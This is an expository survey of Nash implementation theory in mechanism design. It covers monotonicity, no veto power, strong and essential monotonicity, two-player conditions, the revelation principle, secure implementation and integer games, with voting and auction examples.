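Some false announcements are still equilibria. If all three voters prefer *x*, it is an equilibrium for all of them to announce that only voters 1 and 2 prefer it, since nobody wants *y*. The announcement is wrong about voter 3 but leads to the right outcome, and monotonicity guarantees that every other false consensus that is an equilibrium also leads to a right outcome.

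The truthful consensus also has a weakness, because it is not a *strict* equilibrium, in which every player would lose by changing his or her message. Suppose voters 1 and 2 prefer *x*, and all three voters announce *x* and the true state. Each voter has 48 possible messages, since there are two outcomes, eight states and three integers. Voters 1 and 2 can each get *y*, which they don't want, with 24 of their messages, while the other 24 lead to *x*. All 48 of voter 3's messages lead to *x*, so voter 3 has no material reason to send any particular one. The equilibrium is therefore not strict for any of them. The same is true of every consensus in the canonical mechanism, because any player can change his or her integer there without affecting the outcome.

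Such changes can matter even though they don't alter the outcome by themselves. If voter 1 announces *x* with the wrong state, the outcome is still *x*, but the consensus is gone. Voter 3 can now announce *y* with yet another state, start the modulo game and win *y*. The right outcome depends on voters 1 and 2 telling the truth when other messages would serve them equally well, so even a slight motive unrelated to the outcome could lead them to send a different one.

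### When no veto power fails

In an economy with at least three people who always want more, no veto power holds automatically. Each person's favourite allocation gives that person everything, so *n* − 1 people never agree on what is best. The condition is more restrictive in voting. Maskin and Sjostrom note that even the Borda rule violates it if there are more candidates than voters. Suppose there are three voters and four candidates. Two voters rank *b* first and *a* second, while the third ranks *a* first and *b* last. Candidate *a* wins by 10 points to 9, although *n* − 1 voters rank *b* first. The individually rational rule also violates the condition, because one person may rank everyone else's favourite below the status quo.

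A rule that fails the condition may still be implementable, though perhaps not by the canonical mechanism. Maskin's example, which Bochet works through, has three voters and three outcomes. The rule selects *a* if a majority prefers *a* to *b*, and *b* if a majority prefers *b* to *a*. It also selects *c* if all three voters rank *c* first. The rule is monotonic. Consider these two states, in both of which only *a* is right:

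| | Voter 1, state 1 | Voters 2 and 3, state 1 | Voter 1, state 2 | Voters 2 and 3, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | *b* | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Second | *a* | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| Worst | *c* | *c* | *a* | *b* |

Suppose the true state is state 2. Voters 2 and 3 announce *a* and state 1, and voter 1 dissents and asks for *c*. In state 1 voter 1 ranks *c* below *a*, so the planner grants the request. Voters 2 and 3 get their favourite outcome. Voter 1 would prefer *b*, but the dissenter can get only *a* or *c*, and voter 1 prefers *c* to *a*. Nobody gains by deviating, so the mechanism has an equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

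Maskin and Sjostrom call *c* an *awkward outcome* for voter 1. More generally, suppose *a* is right in θ. An outcome *c* in player *j*'s lower contour set at *a* is awkward if, in some other state, *c* is wrong, *j* likes it at least as much as everything else in that set, and all the other players rank it first. Such outcomes cause trouble in any mechanism, not just Maskin's. If *j* could reach *c* by deviating from an equilibrium that leads to *a* in θ, the messages that produce *c* would form an equilibrium in the other state. The planner must therefore prevent *j* from reaching *c*.

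In the example, the planner can refuse voter 1's request for *c*. Voter 1 then cannot change a consensus on *a* and state 1, but voter 1's help is not needed. The rule drops *a* only if a majority comes to prefer *b*, in which case voter 2 or voter 3 must have switched to preferring *b* and can ask for it.

### The exact conditions for three or more players

Write *C*ᵢ(*a*, θ) for what is left of *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ) after the planner removes the awkward outcomes. A rule is *strongly monotonic* if it satisfies the following condition:

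> If *a* ∈ *F*(θ) and *C*ᵢ(*a*, θ) ⊆ *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ′) for every player *i*, then *a* ∈ *F*(θ′).

The proof that monotonicity is necessary also works with the smaller sets, so every implementable rule is strongly monotonic. Strong monotonicity is more demanding than monotonicity because players can ask for fewer outcomes, which gives them fewer ways to break a false consensus. If a rule satisfies no veto power, it has no awkward outcomes, so the two conditions coincide.

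They also coincide for the individually rational rule, even though it violates no veto power. Suppose everyone except *j* ranks *c* first, and *j* likes *c* at least as much as everything in the lower contour set that *c* came from. That set contains the status quo, because the rule never selects an outcome that *j* ranks below the status quo. So nobody ranks *c* below the status quo, which means the rule selects *c* and *c* is not awkward. The rule is therefore implementable with at least three players.

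Moore and Repullo's *Nash Implementation* (1990) gave the first necessary and sufficient condition for three or more players with no restriction on which preferences are possible. That condition is hard to check directly. Sjostrom's *On the necessary and sufficient conditions for Nash implementation* (1991) gave an equivalent one with an algorithm for checking it. The algorithm first removes any outcome that everyone ranks first in some state where the rule does not select it. The mechanism can't include such an outcome, because nobody would move away from it in that state. The algorithm then removes the awkward outcomes from each player's lower contour sets. Removing one can make another awkward, because a player's second choice in the set may become the best one left, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. The rule is implementable if and only if it passes the monotonicity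 test with the sets that remain. If every strict ranking is possible, one round is enough and strong monotonicity is necessary and sufficient.

Danilov's *Implementation via Nash Equilibria* (1992) instead defined the outcomes to keep. An outcome *c* in *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ) is *essential* for player *i* if there is some state in which the rule selects *c* and everything *i* ranks no higher than *c* lies in *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ). *Essential monotonicity* is the monotonicity condition with the sets of essential outcomes in place of the lower contour sets. In the three-voter example, voter 1's lower contour set at *a* in state 1 is {*a*, *c*}. The rule selects *c* only when voter 1 ranks it above everything else, including *b*, which is outside this set, so *c* is not essential. That leaves only *a*, as when the planner removes awkward outcomes.

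Danilov's condition, essential monotonicity, is both necessary and sufficient if every strict ranking of the outcomes is possible. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes it as closing the gap between Maskin's necessary and sufficient conditions, which is true under that assumption. Maskin and Sjostrom cite Yamato's result that, with three or more players, essential monotonicity is sufficient on any domain but necessary only if enough preferences are possible. A planner who knows that some rankings never occur may therefore be able to implement a rule that fails the condition.

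Most voting rules are *neutral*, meaning that they treat all outcomes alike. If two outcomes swap places in everyone's ranking, they also swap places in the rule's selection. Moulin proved in 1983 that, with at least three players and all strict rankings possible, a neutral rule is implementable if and only if it is monotonic.

Xiong (2022), in *Nash implementation by stochastic mechanisms*, observes that almost all later work has followed Maskin's approach rather than Moore and Repullo's. In Maskin's approach, researchers find a condition resembling monotonicity, prove it necessary, and assume no veto power to make it sufficient. This is convenient, and no veto power is usually a weak assumption. But researchers need an exact condition to determine how two notions of implementation are related, because a gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions leaves the relationship unsettled.

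### Lotteries in place of no veto power

A planner can also deal with awkward outcomes by using lotteries. In Bochet's mechanism, if a dissenter asks for *b* and the request passes the usual test, the planner carries out *b* with some fixed probability ε and *a* otherwise. In the three-voter example, voter 1's request for *c* now produces a lottery between *a* and *c*. Voters 2 and 3 would prefer a greater chance of *c*, and either of them can start the integer game to get one, so the unwanted equilibrium disappears. Dissent is still worthwhile for a player facing a harmful false consensus, because even a small chance of something better than *a* is an improvement on *a*.

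Bochet also changes the integer game so that the winner gets a lottery between two outcomes the winner chooses. The higher the winning integer, the more likely the better outcome. Somebody can always gain by naming a higher integer, so the integer game has no equilibrium even if all players agree on what is best. Bochet proves that monotonicity alone is then necessary and sufficient when there are at least three players with strict rankings. The players need not maximise expected utility, as long as they prefer lotteries that move probability from a worse outcome to a better one. In equilibrium the planner never uses a lottery.

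Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, independently reached a similar result. They show that the planner can also use awards, which are extra prizes that nobody receives in equilibrium. Their assumption about preferences is weaker than Bochet's, but according to Bochet, their lottery result requires the rule to satisfy unanimity.

These mechanisms work because a player with a single favourite outcome never likes a lottery best, so *n* − 1 players can't all be satisfied with a lottery. This argument can fail when players have tied favourites. In an example of Bochet's, four people each own one object, and persons 3 and 4 are both indifferent between their two objects. The rule accepts both the original allocation and the one in which persons 3 and 4 swap. Person 1 can then dissent in a way that produces a lottery between these allocations, and nobody has a reason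 to object. This counts as a failure because the rule selects no lotteries, but it is a mild one because the rule accepts both possible results.

Xiong finds the exact condition for social choice functions when players maximise expected utility and their rankings may contain ties. The condition is monotonicity stated for lotteries, with one correction. Suppose the right outcome is one of several that player *i* ranks equal last, and in some other state *i* is indifferent among these outcomes while everyone else ranks them all first. Any of these outcomes that *i* could reach by deviating would be an equilibrium outcome in that other state, where only one outcome is right. The planner must therefore leave *i* no way to change the outcome. The correction has no effect when rankings are strict, because no outcomes tie for last place.

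### Two players

When there are only two players and their reports differ, the planner cannot tell who dissented, which is also why the agreement mechanism fails. The planner's response must therefore deter both players from dissenting.

Suppose *a* is right in θ and *a*′ is right in θ′. A mechanism that implements the rule has an equilibrium (*m*₁, *m*₂) in θ with outcome *a*, and an equilibrium (*m*₁′, *m*₂′) in θ′ with outcome *a*′. Let *b* be the outcome if player 1 sends *m*₁ and player 2 sends *m*₂′. In θ, player 2 could obtain *b* by switching to *m*₂′, so player 2 must rank *b* no higher than *a*. In θ′, player 1 could obtain *b* by switching to *m*₁, so player 1 must rank *b* no higher than *a*′. Maskin and Sjostrom call the requirement that such an outcome exist for every choice of θ, θ′, *a* and *a*′ *weak non-empty lower intersection*.

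Coal and nuclear power serve this purpose in Maskin's energy mechanism. Alice and Bob get coal if she plays Top (the message for state 1) and he plays Right (the message for state 2). Bob ranks coal below oil in state 1, and Alice ranks it below gas in state 2, so neither wants to cause this mismatch. Nuclear power deters the opposite mismatch.

Moore and Repullo found the exact conditions for two players, as did Dutta and Sen in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Two-Person Nash Implementation* (1991). Moore and Repullo considered the two-player case the more important part of their work because most contracts and bargains involve two parties. For two players, Danilov's characterisation also requires the rule to be close to an individually rational one.

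These conditions can be very restrictive. Maskin proved, as did Hurwicz and Schmeidler, that if two players may have any strict rankings of the outcomes, every implementable, weakly Pareto optimal rule is dictatorial, meaning that it selects only outcomes that one particular player ranks first. With three players, the weak Pareto rule is implementable in every environment.

The proof first shows that for every outcome *a*, some player can get *a* whatever the other does. Otherwise, player 1 would have a message that stops player 2 from getting *a*, and player 2 would have one that stops player 1. Let *x* be the outcome when they send these messages. If both rank *a* first and *x* second, *x* is an equilibrium outcome even though both prefer *a*, because neither can get *a* by changing only their own message. The proof then shows that the same player must have this power for every outcome.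 If player 1 could always get *a* and player 2 could always get a different outcome *b*, there would be no equilibrium when player 1 ranks *a* first and player 2 ranks *b* first.

The energy mechanism avoids this problem only because the authority considers two states. Suppose there were a third state in which Alice and Bob both rank gas first and oil second. If they play Top and Left, they get oil. Alice alone could change the outcome only to nuclear power, and Bob alone only to coal, which they like less than oil. Neither would switch, although both prefer gas.

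Some environments rule out the troublesome states. *Price & Choose* (2022) notes that the theorem applies where the players cannot pay each other. It does not apply to exchange economies, where two consumers who want more of everything never agree on the best allocation. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a mechanism that implements any monotonic rule in a two-person exchange economy, if the rule always gives both consumers something. Each consumer announces a state and proposes an allocation that gives both something. If their messages are identical and the rule selects that allocation in the announced state, the planner carries it out. A consumer who disagrees can get the bundle he or she proposes on two conditions. The announced states must differ only in that consumer's tastes, and the bundle must be no better for that consumer, under the tastes the other reported, than the one the other proposed.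 Otherwise, the consumer gets nothing.

Whenever the two disagree, at least one of them ends up with nothing. That consumer can always do better by correcting the other's report of his or her tastes and asking for a sufficiently small bundle, so the two never disagree in equilibrium. Letting people correct only reports about themselves solves the planner's problem of identifying the dissenter. The result is useful mainly for rules that sometimes select several allocations, such as the constrained Walrasian rule. Maskin and Sjostrom cite theorems that together imply that a Pareto optimal social choice function must still be dictatorial if the two consumers may have any standard preferences.

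Lotteries offer another way to avoid dictatorship. In the mechanisms of Laslier, Núñez and Sanver's *A solution to the two-person implementation problem* (2020), the players simultaneously veto a fixed number of options each, and the outcome is drawn at random from those that remain. Suppose there are three options, each player has one veto, and both rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*. If Alice vetoes *a* and Bob vetoes *c*, they get *b*. But Alice can veto *c* instead, which leaves a lottery between *a* and *b* that she prefers to *b*. The dictatorship proof assumes she can't get such an improvement. If rankings are strict, the equilibrium outcomes of these mechanisms are never random and always Pareto efficient. Under mild conditions on preferences over lotteries, the mechanisms implement every Pareto efficient rule that two players can implement in Nash equilibrium. *Pareto Efficient Nash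 Implementation Via Approval Voting* (2015) also uses lotteries, to adapt approval voting to two players. Its mechanism always has an equilibrium in which players don't choose their messages at random, and all such equilibria are at least approximately efficient.

### A compromise that Nash equilibrium cannot reach

None of these methods helps with the compromise rule of Echenique and Núñez, which fails monotonicity with a continuous range of policies just as it did with four options. Suppose two people must choose a policy between 0 and 1, and each prefers policies closer to their ideal point. If the ideal points are 0 and 1, the compromise is 1/2, which each person ranks at least as high as half of all policies. If the second person's ideal point then moves to 1/2, the old compromise becomes that person's favourite policy and does not fall in the first person's ranking, so a monotonic rule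 would keep it. But the compromise moves to 1/3, which each person ranks at least as high as two thirds of all policies. Echenique and Núñez also extend the dictatorship theorem to this setting. If the mechanism is continuous, so that small changes in the messages change the policy only slightly, any Pareto optimal rule it implements in Nash equilibrium is dictatorial.

In their own mechanism, the "multimatum", the two people move in turn. The first proposes a set of policies. The second either picks a policy from that set or rejects it and proposes another set at least as large, from which the first must then pick.

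With ideal points 0 and 1/2, the first person can propose all policies from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, which have a total length of 2/3. The second person likes no policy in this set more than 1/3. Any counterproposal must have a total length of at least 2/3, so it must include a policy no higher than 1/3. The first person would pick the lowest policy available, so the second person can't gain by rejecting the proposal, and takes 1/3.

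This reasoning uses *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires each player's plan to be a best response from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Nash equilibrium would allow empty threats. For example, the first person could propose only the policies from 0 to 1/4 and from 3/4 to 1, and threaten to answer any counterproposal by picking the policy the second person likes least. A counterproposal must have a length of at least 1/2, so it must contain a policy at least 1/4 away from the second person's ideal point. If the second person believed the threat, they could do no better than to accept 1/4. This is a Nash equilibrium with the wrong outcome, provided the second person would respond well to any other proposal. It is not subgame-perfect, because if the second person rejected the proposal and offered all policies from 1/2 to 1, the first person would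 do best to pick 1/2, the second person's favourite, instead of carrying out the threat.

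## When equilibrium play matches truthful reporting

The canonical mechanism asks every player for an outcome, an integer and everyone's preferences. A *direct mechanism* is much simpler, because it asks each player only for his or her own preferences and applies the rule to the answers. A social choice function is *strategy-proof* if truthful reporting is a *dominant strategy* in its direct mechanism, meaning a best choice whatever the others report. The players then don't need to know one another's preferences or predict one another's reports. For a large class of problems, every social choice function that a planner can implement in Nash equilibrium is also strategy-proof.

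### The revelation principle

Suppose a mechanism gives each player a dominant strategy, a message *m*ᵢ\*(*R*ᵢ) that depends only on the player's own ranking *R*ᵢ. The planner can ask the players for their rankings and send these messages for them, so that the outcome is *f*(*R*) = *h*(*m*₁\*(*R*₁), …, *m*ₙ\*(*R*ₙ)). If a player lies, the planner may send a different message, but the player could have sent that message in the original mechanism and would not have gained from it. Truthful reporting is therefore dominant in the new mechanism and leads to the same outcome. This is the revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard first stated in 1973. A similar argument works if players know only their own preferences and choose the message that is best on average, given their beliefs about the others.

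*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* points out that the argument can fail for Nash equilibrium under complete information, because a player's equilibrium message may depend on everyone's preferences. If Alice lies about hers, the planner also changes the message it sends for Bob, but in the original game Alice could change only her own message. The planner can avoid this by asking everyone for the whole state, as in the agreement mechanism, but then every unanimous lie is also an equilibrium.

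Even where the principle holds, it preserves only one equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, notes that the direct mechanism need not reproduce the original mechanism's other equilibria and may have new ones. He calls it a principle of optimism because he proves that it holds in every environment only for planners who judge a mechanism by their favourite equilibrium. Switching to the direct mechanism may also give the planner more or less information. A shop with a posted price learns only which customers value the good at more than that price, whereas truthful reports would reveal each customer's valuation. Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, therefore develop a version of the principle that preserves both the outcome and what the planner learns.

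### False reports that are also equilibria

Alice and Bob bid for a painting worth 10 to her and 6 to him. In a *second-price auction*, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Alice's bid decides only whether she buys at the price set by Bob's bid, and a bid of 10 makes her buy whenever that price is below 10. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for both. If they both bid truthfully, Alice wins and pays 6.

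Now suppose Alice bids 0 and Bob bids 12. Bob wins, pays nothing and gains 6, the most he can. Alice could win only by bidding more than 12, and she would then pay 12 for a painting worth 10 to her. Neither gains by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium with the wrong winner. *Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) shows that second-price auctions have a large set of such equilibria. In this auction, any pair of bids in which Bob bids at least 10 and Alice bids no more than 6 is an equilibrium that Bob wins. Alice's bid of 0 is weakly dominated, because a bid of 10 never does worse and sometimes does better. But Nash equilibrium requires only that her bid be a best response to Bob's actual bid, and no other bid does better than 0 when he bids 12.

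Untruthful equilibria can remain even if the planner can check the reports. *Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026) studies a market where only the seller knows how good an item is and only the buyer knows how much they value quality. A registry announces a statistic about the number of participants of each type, and the market cancels all trade if the reports do not match it. Very little information is enough to make truthful reporting an equilibrium. The registry can number the types, add up the participants' numbers and announce the remainder after dividing by the number of seller qualities or buyer types, whichever is larger. Any single lie changes the remainder and causes all trade to be cancelled.

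Vaccari notes that this check does not rule out other, inefficient equilibria. Suppose two cars sell for 6 and 3, and the buyer who reports the higher valuations gets the better car. Alice values the cars at 10 and 5, and Bob values them at 7 and 4. If each reports the other's type, the reports still match the registry's statistic. Bob gets the better car and gains 1, while Alice gets the other and gains 2. The cars are worth 12 in total to their new owners, compared with 14 under truthful reporting. But if only one buyer switched to the truth, the reports would no longer match and nobody would trade.

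### From monotonicity to strategy-proofness and back

Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Maskin proved in 1979 that monotonicity and strategy-proofness are closely linked for social choice functions. Their results assume that every combination of the players' possible rankings is a possible state, so the rule is defined for whatever rankings the players report as their own.

They also need enough variety in the rankings. Say that *b* *improves on* *a* for a player between two states if the player ranks *a* at least as high as *b* in the first and *b* at least as high as *a* in the second, with at least one of these preferences strict. A domain of preferences is *rich* if it satisfies the following condition:

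Suppose *b* does not rise relative to *a* in anyone's ranking when moving from state θ to state θ′. Then there is a state θ″ such that *a* does not fall in anyone's ranking when moving from θ to θ″, and *b* does not fall in anyone's ranking when moving from θ′ to θ″.

The domain of all strict rankings is rich. We can construct θ″ by moving *a* and *b* to the top two places in every ranking. Since *b* does not improve on *a*, each player either prefers *b* to *a* in θ, so *b* goes first, or prefers *a* to *b* in θ′, so *a* goes first. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, the usual preferences in exchange economies also form a rich domain.

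On a rich domain, every monotonic social choice function is strategy-proof. Suppose that, with the others' reports fixed, the rule selects *a* if Alice reports her true ranking and *b* if she lies. Let θ be the state described by the first set of reports and θ′ the state described by the second. Only Alice's ranking differs, so *b* cannot improve on *a* for anyone else. If it did not improve for Alice either, the rich domain would contain a state θ″ in which *a* had not fallen compared with θ and *b* had not fallen compared with θ′. Monotonicity would then require the rule to select both *a* and *b* in θ″, but a social choice function selects only one outcome. So *b* must improve on *a* for Alice between θ and θ′. This means that she ranks *a* at least as high as *b* in her true ranking, θ's, and does not gain by lying. The same proof shows that when a group lies together, at least one member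 does not gain.

In the other direction, suppose a rule is strategy-proof and all rankings are strict. Suppose also that the rule selects *a* in θ and that *a* does not fall in anyone's ranking between θ and θ′. We can change the players' rankings to those of θ′ one at a time. If changing Alice's ranking made the rule select *c* instead of *a*, strategy-proofness would require her to prefer *a* to *c* under her old ranking and *c* to *a* under her new one. Then *a* would have fallen in her ranking, contrary to our assumption. The rule therefore still selects *a* after each change, so it is monotonic. If there are at least three players and the rule also satisfies no veto power, it is Nash-implementable by Maskin's theorem.

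This second result can fail when players are indifferent between outcomes. The second-price auction is strategy-proof, but the rule behind it, which sets both the winner and the price, is not monotonic. If Bob's valuation drops from 6 to 4, the price Alice pays must also drop from 6 to 4. Yet the old outcome has not fallen in either person's ranking, because Alice's preferences are the same and Bob, who gets nothing, does not care what she pays. Because the rule is not monotonic, no mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium.

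The energy authority's rule from Maskin's lecture shows why the range of possible states matters. It is implementable, but no direct mechanism can make truthful reporting dominant. Suppose Alice reports her state 1 ranking and Bob his state 2 ranking, a combination that never occurs. If Alice's report is true, gas is her favourite, and she could get it by reporting her state 2 ranking, so the truth must also give her gas. If Bob's report is true, oil is his favourite, and he could get it by reporting his state 1 ranking, so the truth must also give him oil. The authority cannot choose both. Maskin's mechanism avoids this problem because it only has to work in the two states that can occur.

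### Dictatorship with three or more outcomes

Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if every strict ranking is possible, a strategy-proof social choice function that can select at least three outcomes is dictatorial, meaning that one player always gets his or her favourite among the outcomes it can select. In 1977 Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite proved the same for monotonic functions, so Nash implementation does not avoid dictatorship either. Maskin and Sjostrom derive this from the results above. An implementable function is monotonic, a monotonic function on this rich domain is strategy-proof, and a strategy-proof function is dictatorial.

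With two players, a short argument shows why there must be a dictator. Suppose the rule selects each outcome in at least one state. If preferences change from a state where it selects *a* to one where both players rank *a* first, *a* has not fallen in either player's ranking, so monotonicity requires the rule to select *a* again. Its choices must therefore be Pareto optimal.

Suppose Alice ranks *a* first and *b* second, while Bob ranks *b* first and *a* second. Both prefer *a* to every remaining outcome, so the rule selects *a* or *b*. Say it selects *a*. Now suppose Bob moves *a* to the bottom of his ranking. The rule must still select *a* or *b*, since both players prefer *b* to every outcome other than *a*. It can't select *b*, or Bob would have gained in the original state by reporting the new ranking. So it selects *a*. Since *a* can't fall any further in Bob's ranking, monotonicity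 implies that Alice gets *a* whenever she ranks it first. If the rule had selected *b* originally, the same argument would show that Bob gets *b* whenever he ranks it first.

So for any two outcomes *x* and *y*, either Alice can always get *x* when it is her favourite or Bob can always get *y* when it is his. If Alice has this power over *a*, Bob cannot have it over *b* or *c*, because the rule could not satisfy them both when their favourites differ. Since Bob lacks it over *c*, Alice must have it over *b*, and since he lacks it over *b*, she must have it over *c*. She is therefore a dictator. This last step needs a third outcome, so it fails when there are only two. The rule could then, for instance, select *a* unless both players prefer *b*. The theorem also does not apply to majority rule between two options with an odd number of voters and strict rankings. That rule is implementable,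 and no group of voters can all gain by lying together.

### Building a direct mechanism from an equilibrium

Researchers in the Soviet Union reached similar ideas by studying planning in organisations whose members have their own goals and private information. Vladimir Burkov founded this field, *active systems theory*, in 1969. Under his "fair play principle", each member gets the plan that is best according to their reported preferences, chosen from a menu that does not depend on their report. Burkov and Enaleev proved in 1985 that truthful reporting is dominant if and only if such menus exist. In the second-price auction, for example, Alice's menu is to buy at Bob's bid or not to buy.

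This school usually starts with an existing procedure and looks for a direct mechanism with the same results, whereas Maskin started with a rule and looked for a game. Dmitry Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (November 2026) includes a 1997 theorem of his about *single-peaked* preferences, where each person has an ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. If the procedure is continuous and responds monotonically to the messages, the planner can compute its equilibrium outcome from the true ideal points. This gives a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium.

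Suppose three councillors must set a budget between 0 and 30 million, and the council adopts the average of their proposals. Their ideal budgets are 5, 12 and 25. If they all proposed their ideals, the budget would be 14, and the first councillor could lower it by proposing less. In equilibrium, the first proposes 0, the third proposes 30, and the second proposes 6, which brings the average to 12. The survey gives a formula for all such cases. With three councillors, the equilibrium budget is the median of their ideals and two fixed numbers, 10 and 20. In this example, the median of 5, 10, 12, 20 and 25 is 12.

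The council could instead ask for the ideals and apply the median formula. Truthful reporting is then a dominant strategy as well as a Nash equilibrium, because lying can't raise the median for a councillor whose ideal is above it, or lower it for one whose ideal is below it. The second councillor also no longer has to work out that the right proposal is 6. Novikov connects this to the theorem of Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, since single-peaked rankings of a finite number of ordered options form a rich domain. He warns that the conclusion does not extend to set-valued rules, narrow domains or procedures with several equilibria.

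The direct mechanism can also have equilibria that produce a budget nobody wants. Suppose all three councillors want a budget of 15 but report 10. The median of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20 is 10, and no councillor can change it alone, so this is an equilibrium. This could not happen with averaging, because if the average were below 15, every councillor would propose 30 to raise it, and then the average would be 30.

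### What other mechanisms can still do

Indirect mechanisms can remove bad equilibria. Whitmeyer constructs an example in which each of two agents has one of two types and the outcome is the pair of reports. Each agent wants to tell the truth if the other does and to lie if the other lies, so they may both tell the truth or both lie. The planner then adds a third message that is better for each agent than lying, whatever the other does. Once neither agent lies, telling the truth is better than sending the third message, so only the truthful equilibrium remains. Mookherjee and Reichelstein studied such *augmented revelation mechanisms*, which add messages to the possible reports, in 1990.

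No direct mechanism can do the same in Whitmeyer's example. The planner's best result requires a different outcome for every pair of types, so no reports are left to produce the outcomes that the third message adds. Money can replace the extra message in some settings. Whitmeyer shows that if types are independent, each agent cares only about their own type, and the planner can use unlimited payments, a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful can come as close as the planner likes to the result of any other mechanism.

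Set-valued rules are another reason to look beyond direct mechanisms. Suppose a seller with at least three bidders wants the painting to go to whoever values it most and does not care about the payments. This rule is monotonic, unlike the rule of the second-price auction. If the right winner changes, either the old winner's valuation has fallen or someone else's has risen, and that person would now buy or sell the painting at a price they would have refused before. With unlimited payments nobody has a favourite outcome, so the no-veto-power condition holds automatically and Maskin's mechanism implements the rule.

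Extra messages don't always remove bad equilibria, however. Repullo showed in 1985 that if a social choice function can be implemented in dominant strategies by some indirect mechanism but not by its direct mechanism, the indirect mechanism still has bad Nash equilibria. He concluded that theorists should replace dominant strategies with Nash equilibrium or its counterpart for private information. Saijo and colleagues agree that bad equilibria are a problem but reject this remedy. Without dominant strategies, a player's best message depends on what the others do, which may be hard to predict, and the players may fail to reach any equilibrium.

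### Secure implementation

Saijo and colleagues propose requiring both properties of the same mechanism. A mechanism *securely implements* a social choice function if, in every state, the players have dominant strategies that lead to the outcome the function selects, and every Nash equilibrium also leads to that outcome.

Let *R* be the players' true rankings and *R*′ a set of reports. If the direct mechanism is strategy-proof and *R*′ is an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to the truth, since *R*′ is an equilibrium, or lose by it, since the truth is dominant. So switching leaves each player exactly as well off. Conversely, if no player's payoff would change by switching alone to the truth, each is already doing as well as possible and *R*′ is an equilibrium. To rule out bad equilibria, the rule must satisfy what Saijo and colleagues call the *rectangular property*:

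> If no player's payoff would change by switching alone from *R*′ to the truth, then *f*(*R*′) = *f*(*R*).

A social choice function is securely implementable if and only if it is strategy-proof and has the rectangular property. The direct mechanism, in which agents report only their preferences, securely implements every such function, so allowing other messages doesn't make any more functions securely implementable.

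The name comes from the two-player case, where the four combinations of true and false reports form the corners of a rectangle. In the auction, Alice's true valuation is 10 and Bob's is 6, but they report 0 and 12. Alice gets nothing against Bob's bid of 12 whether she bids 0 or 10, and Bob gains 6 against Alice's bid of 0 whether he bids 12 or 6. The property fails because neither bidder's payoff changes when that bidder alone switches to the truth, but the winner changes when both do.

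Equilibrium play matches truthful reporting if every lie leaves the liar worse off. Suppose Alice wants a public facility of size 10 and Bob wants one of size 6, and each loses the square of the difference between the actual size and their ideal. The planner builds the average of the two reports and charges each person the square of the difference between the actual size and the other's reported ideal. If Bob reports *r*, Alice's total loss is smallest at a size of (10 + *r*)/2, and she can get that size only by reporting 10. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so the only equilibrium is truthful. The facility has size 8, and each pays 4. Saijo and colleagues find that *Groves mechanisms*, which use payments of this kind to make truthful reporting dominant, achieve secure implementation for many divisible goods. They also prove that secure implementation does not depend on complete information.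 Whatever the players believe about one another, the same direct mechanism gives the right outcome in every state they all consider possible.

Yes-or-no decisions are harder, because many lies leave the decision unchanged. Saijo and colleagues prove that no securely implementable rule always makes the choice with the greater total value, even if the planner can use payments. When people with single-peaked preferences vote over a range of options without payments, every securely implementable rule is either dictatorial or sometimes Pareto inefficient. Median voting fails for the same reason it did with the council's budget. According to Saporiti, the difficulty in voting arises because any vote is a best response for voters who cannot change the result, so Nash equilibrium does not restrict how they vote.

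### A laboratory comparison

In *Secure implementation experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006) tested whether bad equilibria matter in practice by comparing two strategy-proof mechanisms. The first was the pivotal mechanism for a yes-or-no public project, in which people pay only if their report changes the decision, and then pay what the change costs the others. It has many Nash equilibria, some of them bad. The second was a Groves mechanism with single-peaked preferences, which has only one Nash equilibrium. To keep confusion about the rules from affecting the results, they put subjects in pairs and showed them tables of the payoffs from each combination of choices, without explaining the mechanism.

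According to Bochet and Tumennasan (2023), subjects in the mechanism with bad equilibria played their dominant strategies barely 50 per cent of the time and got stuck at those equilibria. The rate was much higher in the secure mechanism. So a dominant strategy is not enough to make people tell the truth, even when they can see the payoffs.

The experiment does not show why. Subjects in the pivotal mechanism may have reached bad equilibria by adapting to one another's choices, or they may have had too little reason to look for the dominant strategy because many lies did not reduce their payoffs. The two explanations are hard to separate because, in any bad equilibrium of a strategy-proof mechanism, each player's report earns the same payoff as the truth would, given what the others report.

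## Integer games and unwanted mixed-strategy equilibria

The canonical mechanism needs an integer game or a modulo game to avoid the bad equilibria that direct mechanisms can have, and both devices have serious faults. Players who disagree have no stable way to play an integer game. In a modulo game, it can be an equilibrium for them to pick their numbers at random, which sometimes gives the wrong outcome.

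### Naming the highest number

Suppose Alice wants gas, Bob wants oil, and whoever names the higher whole number chooses, with ties going to Bob. If Alice names 5 and Bob names 3, Bob would rather name 6, Alice would then rather name 7, and so on, so no pair of numbers is an equilibrium. Choosing numbers at random doesn't produce an equilibrium either, because each player could bring their chance of winning as close to 1 as they liked by naming a high enough number, and they can't both win. This is why, in Maskin's proof, messages that lead to the integer game can form an equilibrium only if the players already have their favourite outcome.

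If Alice knows which number Bob will name, any higher number is a best reply, but if she is unsure, she may have none. Suppose she thinks Bob names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. She wins with probability 511/512 if she names 10 and 1,023/1,024 if she names 11, and her chance of winning keeps rising with each higher number, so no number is best.

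Matthew Jackson objected in 1992 that equilibrium theory makes no prediction about how people play such a game. They still have to name numbers, somebody wins, and the planner carries out the winner's wish, which may be the wrong outcome. A defender can reply that the canonical mechanism as a whole always has an equilibrium, the truthful consensus, so players who reach an equilibrium get a right outcome. But the integer game gives them no reason to move towards the truth. It removes a bad equilibrium by ensuring that somebody always wants to change their number, whatever the social choice rule.

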